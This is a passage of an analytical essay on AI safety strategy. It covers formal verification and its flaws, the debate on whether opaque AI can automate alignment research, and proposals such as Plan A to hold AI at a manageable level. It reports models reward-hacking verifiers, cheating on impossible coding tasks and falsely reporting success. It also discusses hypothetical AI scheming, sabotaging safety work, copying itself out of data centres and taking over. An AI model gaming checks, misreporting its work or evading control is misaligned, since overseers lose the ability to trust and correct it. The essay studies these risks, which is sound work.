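*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that training against Dafny's verifier raised a model's average reward from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but that the model was partly exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a better training method raised the pass rate from 9.7 to only 31.1 per cent. Ma and colleagues list other ways to cheat, such as weakening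 the specification or telling the verifier to assume what it needs to prove. They compared every submission with the original specification and scored these cheats below an honest partial proof. That stops a model from changing the specification, but it can't repair one that was already too weak.

Programs can also pass verification at a high rate when the proofs cover very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for writing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7 per cent of those contained no formal claim about what their result should be. The verifier had confirmed only more basic things, such as that the program would eventually stop. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11 to 15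 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

People make these mistakes even when writing specifications is the whole job. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. AI agents spotted the errors, which gives some reason for hope. Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed mistakes that human reviewers had missed. AI can therefore catch specifications that contradict themselves or their descriptions, but no proof can show whether a description matches what people really want.

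Cryptography is close to the best case, because official standards already define the right answer. Microsoft has released verified code for some of these standards, and its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how AI agents write proofs for that code that anyone can check independently. Most tasks that neural networks are good at have no such definition. People train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This is much easier to write in logic, but any proof has to assume something about how often the car's cameras are wrong.

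Andrew Dickson makes a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to it. Tegmark and Omohundro can answer this for their easier examples, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without a valid password. But they also imagine biochemical design systems that produce only molecules provably safe for humans. That would require a formal model of how any molecule might affect the human body, which nobody has.

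#### Flaws in the tools

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide an attack in a compiler, a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which they mostly can't. The rigged compiler adds a secret way in whenever it translates the Unix login program. It also recognises the compiler's own source code and adds both tricks to the new copy. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong, but every new copy built with the rigged compiler will still carry the attack.

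An AI that wrote the compiler as well as the software could do the same to a proved program, because a proof about source code doesn't cover what a rigged compiler adds afterwards. David A. Wheeler described a defence called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an independent source, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been rigged, the final output should match its machine code bit for bit. If it has been rigged, the two will differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching trick. The test still works if the second compiler has many ordinary faults.

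The same idea applies to proof checkers, since one may reject a false proof that another accepts. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance and which the proof checker Lean accepted. The proof was false and exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the flaw got past even the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that might be dishonest. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this flaw but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

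A second checker helps against accidents and against attackers who know only one of the two. It helps less against a builder who can search both for weaknesses, as highly capable AI might. But the same abilities help defenders. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A checker as short as Metamath's would also have fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed.

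Some of the software around a proved program usually has no proof. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports two bugs that affected lean-zip, a file compression program with proofs in Lean. One was in the code that supports Lean programs as they run, where a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could overflow a block of memory. The other was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives, which used the file sizes listed in the archive without checking them. The proofs did not rule out either bug. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by extending the proofs to the operating system and the hardware, which makes the product more trustworthy but adds to the work.

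An untrusted builder can therefore make a trustworthy product, but mainly where people can say exactly what they want and prevent the builder from tampering with the checking tools. Access control and cryptography meet these conditions fairly well, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't, so people would have to settle for proofs of a few chosen properties of the assistant.

### What the view assumes about dates

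Temporary lock-in will do little harm only if the rebuild date comes early enough for people to write the specifications, check the new software and install it in the dangerous uses by the danger date or soon after. Writing the specifications could take much of that time, because that step is still left to humans. Tan notes that expert mathematicians once needed a month just to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean. In November 2025 Tegmark said that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal. In the slides for his April 2026 talk, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026), he still leaves the specifications to humans and asks for help in filling out both the specifications and the proofs. AI may speed this up considerably. In Sosso and colleagues' tests, the best agent wrote valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of short English descriptions,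 though the agents themselves judged which were valid. The most dangerous software will be much harder to describe than a benchmark exercise.

Other parts of the route could reduce the harm before the replacement is complete. Securing nuclear weapons and pathogen laboratories would lower the hazard rate while opaque systems were still in use. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest requiring an opaque AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, which would provide some protection without any extraction. They point out that control over AI chips could slow the most advanced AI, which would delay the danger date.

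Extraction is the step most likely to determine when the rebuild can happen. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a network may have to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. Tegmark's conjecture adds to the problem, because it implies that the share of knowledge that can be extracted is largest close to superintelligence. An earlier rebuild would probably require the other method, in which a second AI studies the network from outside and the network doesn't need to understand itself. Leike's proposal needs a similar head start, because AI has to become a useful alignment researcher before it can cause a catastrophe, and early enough for people to use its results.

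## The case that the danger arrives before the rebuilding

Critics of these plans doubt that there will be any such head start. An AI able to replace neural networks with something people understand would have to be an outstanding researcher, they argue, and an outstanding researcher whose workings nobody understands is already a danger. In steps, the objection is:

1. Rebuilding general competence in a transparent form takes research ability at or above the best human level.
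2. AI systems with that ability can already do irreversible harm.
3. Those systems will be opaque when they reach it.
4. People will therefore have to survive an opaque system, or trust one, before any transparent system of comparable ability exists.

In the timing model, this puts the danger date no later than the rebuild date. Since people also need time to install the new systems, some exposure is inevitable. The objection is about general competence, so it allows that verified software for cryptography or access control could arrive much earlier. It also assumes that nobody will have adequate safeguards by then.

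### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

Joe Rogero, who has also written for MIRI, defended the objection in an October 2025 post called *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*. The post is part of *Against Muddling Through*, a sequence criticising plans in which AI does most of the alignment work. He was arguing against a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt imagined AI systems that outdo top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital fields, and that are aligned well enough for their developers to hand them the safety work.

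Rogero thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that abilities like these, combined with the speed and ubiquity of modern language models, would be enough to take over the world. He is over 90 per cent confident that an AI able to solve alignment would also be able to ask why it should. Instructions always leave some conflicts unresolved, and an AI that consulted a person about every trade-off would never get anything done, so it has to be good at reconciling competing goals. Rogero expects it to be just as good at reconciling its own goals, especially since its job would be to spend years of subjective time studying what motivates AI, and so to discover any difference between its goals and what people want.

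There might still be a range of capability in which AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a sweet spot. Rogero thinks this range would be narrow, that developers don't have the tools to build systems that fall within it, and that the leading companies would go straight past it in pursuit of more capable systems.

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium* (2024), reach a similar conclusion from the speed of AI progress. Once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research too, and they expect it to advance quickly to superintelligence. Living safely alongside superintelligence would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and they suspect there isn't enough time. On this view, the plans get the order wrong, because developers would have the powerful AI researcher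 before they had the means of controlling it.

Connor Leahy has drawn a parallel with computer security, where people usually make a complex program secure by restricting how they write it. Proving anything about an arbitrary program from the internet is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro would probably agree, which is why they want to discard the network once someone has extracted what it knows, but someone has to train and run the network before that can happen.

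Rogero, Leahy and their colleagues write about alignment, which is a somewhat different task from rebuilding. Rebuilding could be easier, because people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. It could also be harder, because a transparent system must match the competence of the network it replaces, whereas an alignment method can leave the network in place.

### Why MIRI doubts that opaque AI can do the work

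MIRI's *The Problem* gives the fullest case against trusting an opaque system with this job. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them, so they cannot put a specific goal into a network or verify that it is there. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training an AI to be helpful may likewise give it some other goal that leads to helpful behaviour only until the AI has new options.

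MIRI also expects any AI that is good at long projects to pursue its goals persistently, since long projects keep running into obstacles. People who try to change its goals or switch it off would be obstacles too. Alignment research is a long project, so an AI that can do it well is likely to be persistent in this way.

Testing would not settle whether such a system was safe. A candidate for high office who behaves well when given power in a board game, knowing he is being watched, might still abuse the office. The real test would come when the AI could actually take over, and people might not survive if it failed. MIRI concludes that people would have to solve many of the problems on the "first critical try".

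MIRI doesn't expect better interpretability to make the plan work either. In its view, the same machinery makes a system both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate dangerous part for engineers to find and remove. Training the system not to have dangerous thoughts may only hide them. MIRI accepts that people could in principle build AI without these defects, but describes this as a long-term hope. In a briefing, MIRI (2024) called plans to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence unsound.

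People also might not recognise a correct solution. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes developers who find a flaw in an AI's alignment plan and ask for another. They can repeat this until the plan is too complicated for them to find any flaws, even if it has some.

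This can happen even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong without scheming. Developers can't safely release a powerful AI to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and signals from inside the network. People must judge how much this evidence reveals, and their judgement may be systematically wrong. Training AI systems to do research that wins human approval then removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

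Combining the results is also a problem because the tests may share errors. Suppose each of five tests has a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous system. All five will pass it once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but could pass it in one case in ten if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

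The claim about a first critical try is much more controversial. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that safeguards can evolve incrementally along with the models. It also quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because the capital that new models require will stop any one of them from gaining a decisive advantage. Gradual progress makes each new system more like the last one people tested, but tests of a system that could not have taken over give only indirect evidence about one that could.

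In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI write that automated alignment research "might work" if AI companies had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are today. They still call it an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and a stronger version would have a better chance but be more dangerous. Developers would need either to align the early systems or to get useful work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely. This position is easier to defend than the stronger claim that opaque AI can never do the work.

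### Greenblatt's replies

In the comments on Rogero's post, Greenblatt accepted much of its argument. He doesn't claim that AI too weak to rebel could fully automate safety work, since an AI that people really deferred to on safety would be able to take over almost by definition. He disagrees with Rogero about whether such an AI would be misaligned.

He pointed out that arguments for doom often concern AI far beyond human ability, which people would struggle to align directly. A system only just capable enough to take over the research might be much easier to align, and it could then work on aligning its successors. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives one reason to think so. AI systems with more powerful opaque reasoning (reasoning that people cannot read) are more likely to become misaligned to the point of strategically deceiving their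 developers. A system that is barely capable enough should therefore be safer than a more capable one.

Rogero replied that nobody knows how to engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong. He argued that weakness can make an AI easier to control, but not easier to align. He also asked whether Greenblatt meant an AI that would steer entirely towards human values, even after reflecting on them. He thought that anyone who understood minds well enough to build that could mostly apply the same understanding to superintelligence.

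Greenblatt had meant the much less demanding requirement that the AI not scheme against its developers and that it robustly try to serve their interests on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. In sufficiently powerful systems, both would have to hold even after the AI reflected on its motives and options. He agreed that this was probably hard to achieve.

He also questioned the assumption that the AI would have misaligned goals. He thinks it reasonably likely that systems at this level will not scheme by default, even once they understand their situation better and without a major advance in steering AI. His claim was that dedicated work could substantially reduce the risk, not that the default course is safe.

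Rogero replied that the plan presupposes misalignment, because anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need its help to solve alignment. But an alignment method might work on a system at the level of human experts and fail on one far beyond them. People would then still need the trustworthy system's help to align the more capable one.

His longer answer was that developers can train for competence but not for goodness, and that today's language models are misaligned insofar as they have goals at all. Others who take the danger seriously disagree about current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for an Anthropic audience, describes most of them as "pretty well aligned". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that current alignment is not good enough to leave the rest to an automated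 researcher, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) among the unsolved problems. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. An AI that behaves like this would be a poor judge of its own safety research, though it may have no plan to seize power.

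Rogero thinks partial alignment makes hardly any difference, because an AI with any goals incompatible with its developers' could get more of what it wants by seizing power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Philosophers often call a goal misaligned if it is merely undesirable from a human point of view. But such a goal would motivate a takeover only if the AI cared about it so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh how bad the AI considers disempowering humanity to be. An AI with a slight preference for long reports is misaligned in the ordinary sense, but it might gain very little from a takeover.

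Greenblatt also argued that weaker AI, under human control, can do a great deal of work before anyone hands over the research, so people could put far more effort into aligning the first system they have to trust. The weaker AI could also help them buy time or enhance human abilities. Another commenter added that people might get useful work out of the AI even if it knew it was misaligned.

Rogero doubts that AI can make meaningful progress on alignment before it is competent enough to be catastrophically dangerous, and notes that buying time doesn't require AI labour. Greenblatt suspects that the two of them mean different things by "alignment". He means the nearer task of making AI that is somewhat more capable than top human experts safe to defer to, and he thinks weaker systems can make progress on that.

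Greenblatt and Rogero also differ about how much work is enough. Greenblatt imagines a company that spends 5 per cent of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover. He roughly guessed that people would be fine if they got the equivalent of more than 100,000 AI agents working in parallel for 20 years before AI advanced three standard deviations beyond the level at which it took over the research. He said this was somewhat more conservative than his actual view. Rogero puts a 70 per cent probability on the claim that any amount of thinking sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to defeat humanity. He imagines that people will have done about 0.1 per cent of the work needed to align superintelligence by the time of the handover, and he thinks that spending 95 per cent of the effort on capability would leave safety further behind. Both are guessing, and experiments with systems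 too weak to threaten anyone can only partly test their guesses.

If Greenblatt is right, people will still have to trust an opaque system before a general transparent one exists, but they may be able to do so at an acceptable risk. In the timing model, he is arguing for a lower hazard rate during the exposure.

### Misalignment, misuse and the seizure of power

Rogero and Greenblatt were discussing misaligned AI, but people could also cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them. Terrorists might use it to make a biological weapon, or a small group might use it to take control of a country. Transparency would probably help most against misalignment. If people could inspect a system's goals, or prove limits on what it could do, they would be less likely to deploy one that would act against them.

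It would help less against misuse, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is also useful to a murderer. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls this the AGI alignment dilemma, in which failing to align AGI risks human disempowerment and succeeding risks catastrophic misuse by humans. It concludes that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Proofs could block some routes to misuse. Scher and colleagues observe that it is relatively easy to write inputs that get round the restrictions on today's models. Verified access controls would make at least some attacks harder. But a criminal with his own copy of a readable program could find the part that refuses his request and delete it.

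The danger from misuse may also arrive earlier. An AI could help an amateur make a pathogen without being good enough to reinvent AI, so this danger could come well before any rebuilding, even if the objection is wrong about how much ability rebuilding takes. The period of exposure would then be longer, but each year of it would add less to the harm from lock-in, because transparent systems would carry much of the same risk.

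A small group trying to seize power would want an AI that obeys it. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects developers to align the first AGIs to take orders, partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power. He warns that vicious people could tell their AGI to attack first while better people hope for peace. Scher and colleagues think that control of superintelligence could end up with one to ten people. Transparency would protect against such a seizure of power only if outsiders could inspect the system. They might discover, for example, a hidden instruction to obey one executive even when he breaks the law. If only the owners can read the system, being able to read it may make them more confident that it will obey.

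How much the lock-in matters therefore depends on which danger is largest. Suppose opaque systems carry a hazard of 3 per cent a year from misalignment, 1 per cent from misuse and 1 per cent from a seizure of power, and that transparency would remove nine tenths of the misalignment hazard, a fifth of the misuse hazard and none of the hazard from a seizure of power. Transparency would then cut the total from 5 to 2.1 per cent a year, so four years with opaque rather than transparent systems would lower the chance of survival by 10.1 percentage points. If the misalignment hazard were 1 per cent and the misuse hazard 3 per cent, the same four years would lower it by 5.1 points.

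Scher and colleagues regard misalignment as the greater danger because they think humanity could probably survive the other dangers. But Herd thinks a conflict between people who control AGI could lead to extinction or permanent dystopia.

### The premise that carries the most weight

The leading systems are opaque now, and Greenblatt grants that AI able to run safety research by itself could take over. The objection therefore depends most on its claim that rebuilding requires AI that is at least as good at research as the best humans. If weaker AI could do the rebuilding, transparent systems might arrive before the danger, even if MIRI is right about powerful opaque systems.

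Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong version of the claim for alignment, writing that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem and that people would need one that surpasses humanity's geniuses. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to their book, argues that an AI people can trust with one-year research projects may be enough. That system might build another that can be trusted with two-year projects, and so on. To take over, the first system would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those it was trained on, so its good behaviour would not at first have to extend to a wholly new situation.

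The reply also describes 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher working at ten times human speed. In a month, they would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work, but each would have only ten months to think, which may be too little if the important ideas have to come one after another. Using so many copies also makes the work dangerous again, since thousands of systems might be able to do together what none could do alone. One commenter objected that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where it is easy to check whether it has altered a test. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether an argument about alignment is misleading.

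How hard a problem is for one person is a poor guide to the total work it takes. Newton's mechanics probably required a rarer mind than the first practical rockets, but the rockets took many more hours of work. If rebuilding is more like rocketry, large numbers of limited systems could do it in small pieces. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) likewise doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea from an AI scientist. But it also expects no clear gap between the arrival of expert-level AI researchers and the large-scale deployment of powerful agents, so if rebuilding requires expert-level AI, that AI might arrive too late.

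In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods. He suggests doing a huge amount of this work to help automate the rest of alignment research safely. Much of the rebuilding is work of this kind, though deciding what to prove fits less well.

The claim would be false if AI that could not cause irreversible harm, even in large numbers, built a transparent replacement for a capable general-purpose network. For example, several narrow systems, each useless outside its own part of the job, might turn a large language model into readable software. The software would have to translate, plan and write programs about as well as the model, including on tasks its builders had never tried. Tegmark and Liu's extraction of an algorithm for adding numbers is too small an example to show that this can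 be done. Better theorem proving would not be enough without progress on extraction. It would be strong evidence for the objection if extraction kept failing until AI matched the best human researchers and then began to work.

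## The case for holding AI at a useful but manageable level

When the dangerous period begins is partly a choice, because developers decide when to build stronger systems and governments can make them wait. If AI stayed for a while at a level where it could help replace the dangerous opaque systems but could not get past its safeguards, people might finish replacing them before that period began.

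Suppose AI becomes able to build transparent systems in January 2030, people then need three years to build and install them, and AI becomes able to defeat its safeguards in July 2030. Without restraint, the exposure lasts two and a half years. If developers hold AI at its early 2030 level for thirty months, the danger date moves to January 2033, when the replacement is complete, so there is no exposure. An eighteen-month hold would cut the exposure to one year. But a hold in 2028 would delay the danger and the rebuilding by the same amount, so it would not shorten the exposure unless people could use the time to make progress without AI's help.

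### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith explained the reasoning for such a hold in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI does the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved AI does the research faster. In the safety loop, AI that people can already manage helps them get better at managing stronger AI. That includes making new systems safe, judging how risky the next step would be, and holding back if the risk is too high. To stay in control, people need the safety loop to keep ahead of the capabilities loop or slow it down.

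The danger is that AI will speed up capabilities research but not safety research. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster while safety research still depended on human labour, capabilities would advance by a decade's worth of progress for every year of safety work. Carlsmith thinks this would probably end in disaster if alignment is fairly hard and nobody slows down much. He thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up now on using AI for safety, partly because he doubts the world could manage a long global pause instead.

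Much of the work he has in mind would leave neural networks in place. AI could verify enough code to make computers far harder to break into, watch for rogue AI, or design ways of monitoring chips so that rival countries could trust an agreement. In a footnote, he also includes "new and more verifiably-secure paradigms" among the things AI could help develop. Rebuilding AI on such a paradigm is therefore one of many jobs in the safety loop, and it would compete with the others for computers. The others may deserve priority at first, since better protection can postpone the danger date while rebuilding continues.

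### The sweet spot

AI in Carlsmith's sweet spot is capable enough to improve safety radically but unable to disempower humanity. The second condition depends partly on the countermeasures in place. A system that could copy itself out of a poorly guarded data centre might be unable to leave a well-guarded one, so better security widens the sweet spot without changing the AI.

The level at which AI is useful but manageable may also differ between kinds of safety work. For example, AI might be able to help countries negotiate before it can do alignment research. To undo the lock-in, AI must be able to build transparent alternatives, which may take more capability than either of those tasks.

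Carlsmith argues for holding AI inside this range because people may tolerate only a limited amount of restraint. Pausing earlier gives people more time, but the AI available is too weak to make radical improvements. If they pause later, they have to work with systems that could take over and rely on them to choose not to. He calls that later stage the "spicy zone" and thinks people may eventually have to enter it, but only after enough progress on shaping AI's motivations.

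He doesn't think the argument is conclusive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments would practise cooperating and start building the inspection systems they need. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race towards the danger point and stop at the last moment.

A commenter on the essay objected that humanity's survival depends on every developer, not just one. Carlsmith replied that he had considered more complicated models and chosen a simple one. A simple model seems reasonable for one company's decisions, but a hold on AI capabilities can delay the danger for the whole world only if it covers every developer who could reach the dangerous level.

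### Ways to miss the sweet spot

Rogero and MIRI give reasons to think there may be no sweet spot. Carlsmith also worries that, even if one exists, AI will pass through it too fast for it to matter. How long AI stays there depends on how wide the sweet spot is, how quickly AI advances by default, and how much people can slow down if they try. In the example above, AI passes through the sweet spot in six months if unrestrained, but the replacement takes three years.

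Even with plenty of time, people might fail to get useful work out of the AI, partly because safety research is hard to judge. A power-seeking AI might also do honest work on making AI more capable while secretly sabotaging the work on safety.

AI could also learn to automate capabilities research much earlier than it learns to do useful safety work, which Carlsmith calls uneven capability arrival. The capabilities loop would then run at full speed before the safety loop started. Developers who held AI at that point would have a system that was good at making stronger AI but not much use for anything they needed. To reach a more useful level, they would have to allow some further progress without letting AI drive it too quickly.

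### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement to hold AI at a useful but manageable level. Its report *AI 2040* (2026) describes a course of action called Plan A, year by year. The six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Greenblatt, who debated Rogero. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040.

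80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, sets out the terms of his proposed agreement. Governments would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which automated research makes AI rapidly more capable. Developers would publish their training methods and what happens in their research data centres, although customers' use of AI would stay private. Companies in other countries could catch up with the leaders. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the computers the other had added since signing.

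The agreement has to work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how each could check on the other. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records would help inspectors find the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites, where the other's auditors could see what kind of work the chips were doing.

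AI would continue to improve under a shared limit until the mid-2030s, when both countries would pause at about the level of top human experts. Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still recommends it because he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues.

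### What would replace the neural networks

Plan A would keep neural networks at first. During the pause, up to billions of AI systems would do research inside guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. According to Alexander, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. People would also read the systems' written reasoning, hire teams to attack the defences, and deliberately create some misaligned systems to learn what such systems could do.

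Transparent designs come late in this sequence. According to 80,000 Hours, developers would first build these controls. They would then use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make expert-level AI that was honest, though perhaps not in every situation. Vast numbers of those systems would do alignment research to try to produce "robustly understandable or provably safe systems". Alexander describes the best case as replacing today's AI with something "more mathematical" that people could prove to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction.

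In the timing model, the replacement would come after AI reached the level of top experts but before superintelligence. If the controls held in between, the opaque systems could not cause a catastrophe and the danger date would still lie ahead. If the controls failed, the dangerous period would already have begun, with billions of opaque AI researchers at work.

The replacement is also only a best case. In Alexander's account, once people were very certain that their AI was fully aligned, they would give it the final say over nuclear weapons, so that no human could launch them in a coup. Without a switch to provable designs, that AI might still be a neural network that people trusted because of tests and explanations. Plan A could therefore leave people locked in to opaque AI even after it ended the dangerous period.

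One reader doubted that the controls would work even on AI of this level. The AI Futures Project answered that if the controls failed, people would have to pause at a lower level where they worked. That would be safer, but a weaker AI may not be able to do the rebuilding, and the pause would then give people time without the help they had counted on.

### Secret projects and cheaper methods

80,000 Hours notes that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander gives several reasons why the pause probably couldn't last that long. One is that a government could secretly train a dangerous AI on the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors might miss. The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade, so people would need to finish their work on alignment before then.

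A reader asked why the secret project would take so long to reach superintelligence, when the pause would start only about a year before superintelligence was due and the project could use everyone else's published research. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on computing power. In its scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research, so the secret project has about 1/200 as much computing power as the world uses for that research. This is a good reason to expect the project to be slow, but it doesn't show how many years the project would take. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

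A method that needed very few chips would be worse, because inspectors could count every data centre and still miss the danger. Plan A tries to prevent this by making progress come mainly from more computing power. It predicts that the duty to publish would discourage research on new methods, since rivals could copy any discovery at once. But a commenter quotes co-author Romeo Dean as conceding that discouraging this research would depend mostly on regulation.

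Another commenter described how regulation might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. By the time the small, overworked American regulator raises this with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. Some months later, signs emerge that it makes AI more likely to scheme, but by then everybody depends on it. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow new methods by more than a factor of two and had more confidence in controlling physical equipment.

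A stricter agreement could also restrict what researchers may study or publish. Scher and colleagues propose limiting dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The AI Futures Project is open to restrictions on sharing ideas but worries that they would make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the developers' safety claims.

Using the pause to develop a transparent alternative would require research on new algorithms. Rules strict enough to stop powerful algorithms that need little computing power might also stop that research. If the research succeeded, the result might run on fewer chips than a neural network, making the agreement harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project accepts that people probably can't solve alignment without making some algorithmic progress as a side effect. Regulators would have to judge each line of research by both its safety benefits and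 the computing power it might save, which nobody can know in advance.

### If the agreement collapses

Alexander expects any agreement to break down eventually. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, but the final one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two.

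An early collapse of the pause could leave the world worse off than if it had never paused. Kokotajlo points out that countries would have kept building computers, so they might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. AI could then pass through what remained of the sweet spot much faster. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the other's new machines. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. Destroying them would return computing power to roughly its earlier level, but people would remember any algorithms they had learned in the meantime. They would also keep any transparent systems they had finished, so even a failed pause could shorten the exposure to opaque AI.

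A commenter suggested dismantling the chip industry instead. If governments destroyed the factories and the machines that equip them, the commenter estimated, rebuilding the industry and training leading AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the agreement. The AI Futures Project called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret stock of 100,000 chips would give a much bigger advantage in a world that had given up most of its computers. Dismantling the industry would also leave much less AI labour for the rebuilding, so it suits people who think AI's help is not worth the danger.

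Soares, of MIRI, is close to that view. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as doubting that the plan would work as written, because people who work with AI on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He still calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He hopes that attempting it would produce enough evidence of the danger to convince world leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

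### Whether anyone would brake in time

Without an agreement, a hold depends on individual developers, who are under pressure from their competitors. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises an alternative by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company that leads its rivals by one to twelve months. The company would normally keep developing its AI until the AI could take over safety research, then pause at that level for most of its lead. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They expect real companies to do worse, passing the important thresholds without ever deliberately stopping.

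An agreement would instead need governments to slow AI development. Alexander thinks China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Mowshowitz reports the objection that China might agree to equality but would never sign a deal that preserved an American lead, and the United States would insist on one that did. He grants that it would be hard to find terms both could accept, but says that many deals have looked impossible until there was enough pressure to sign them.

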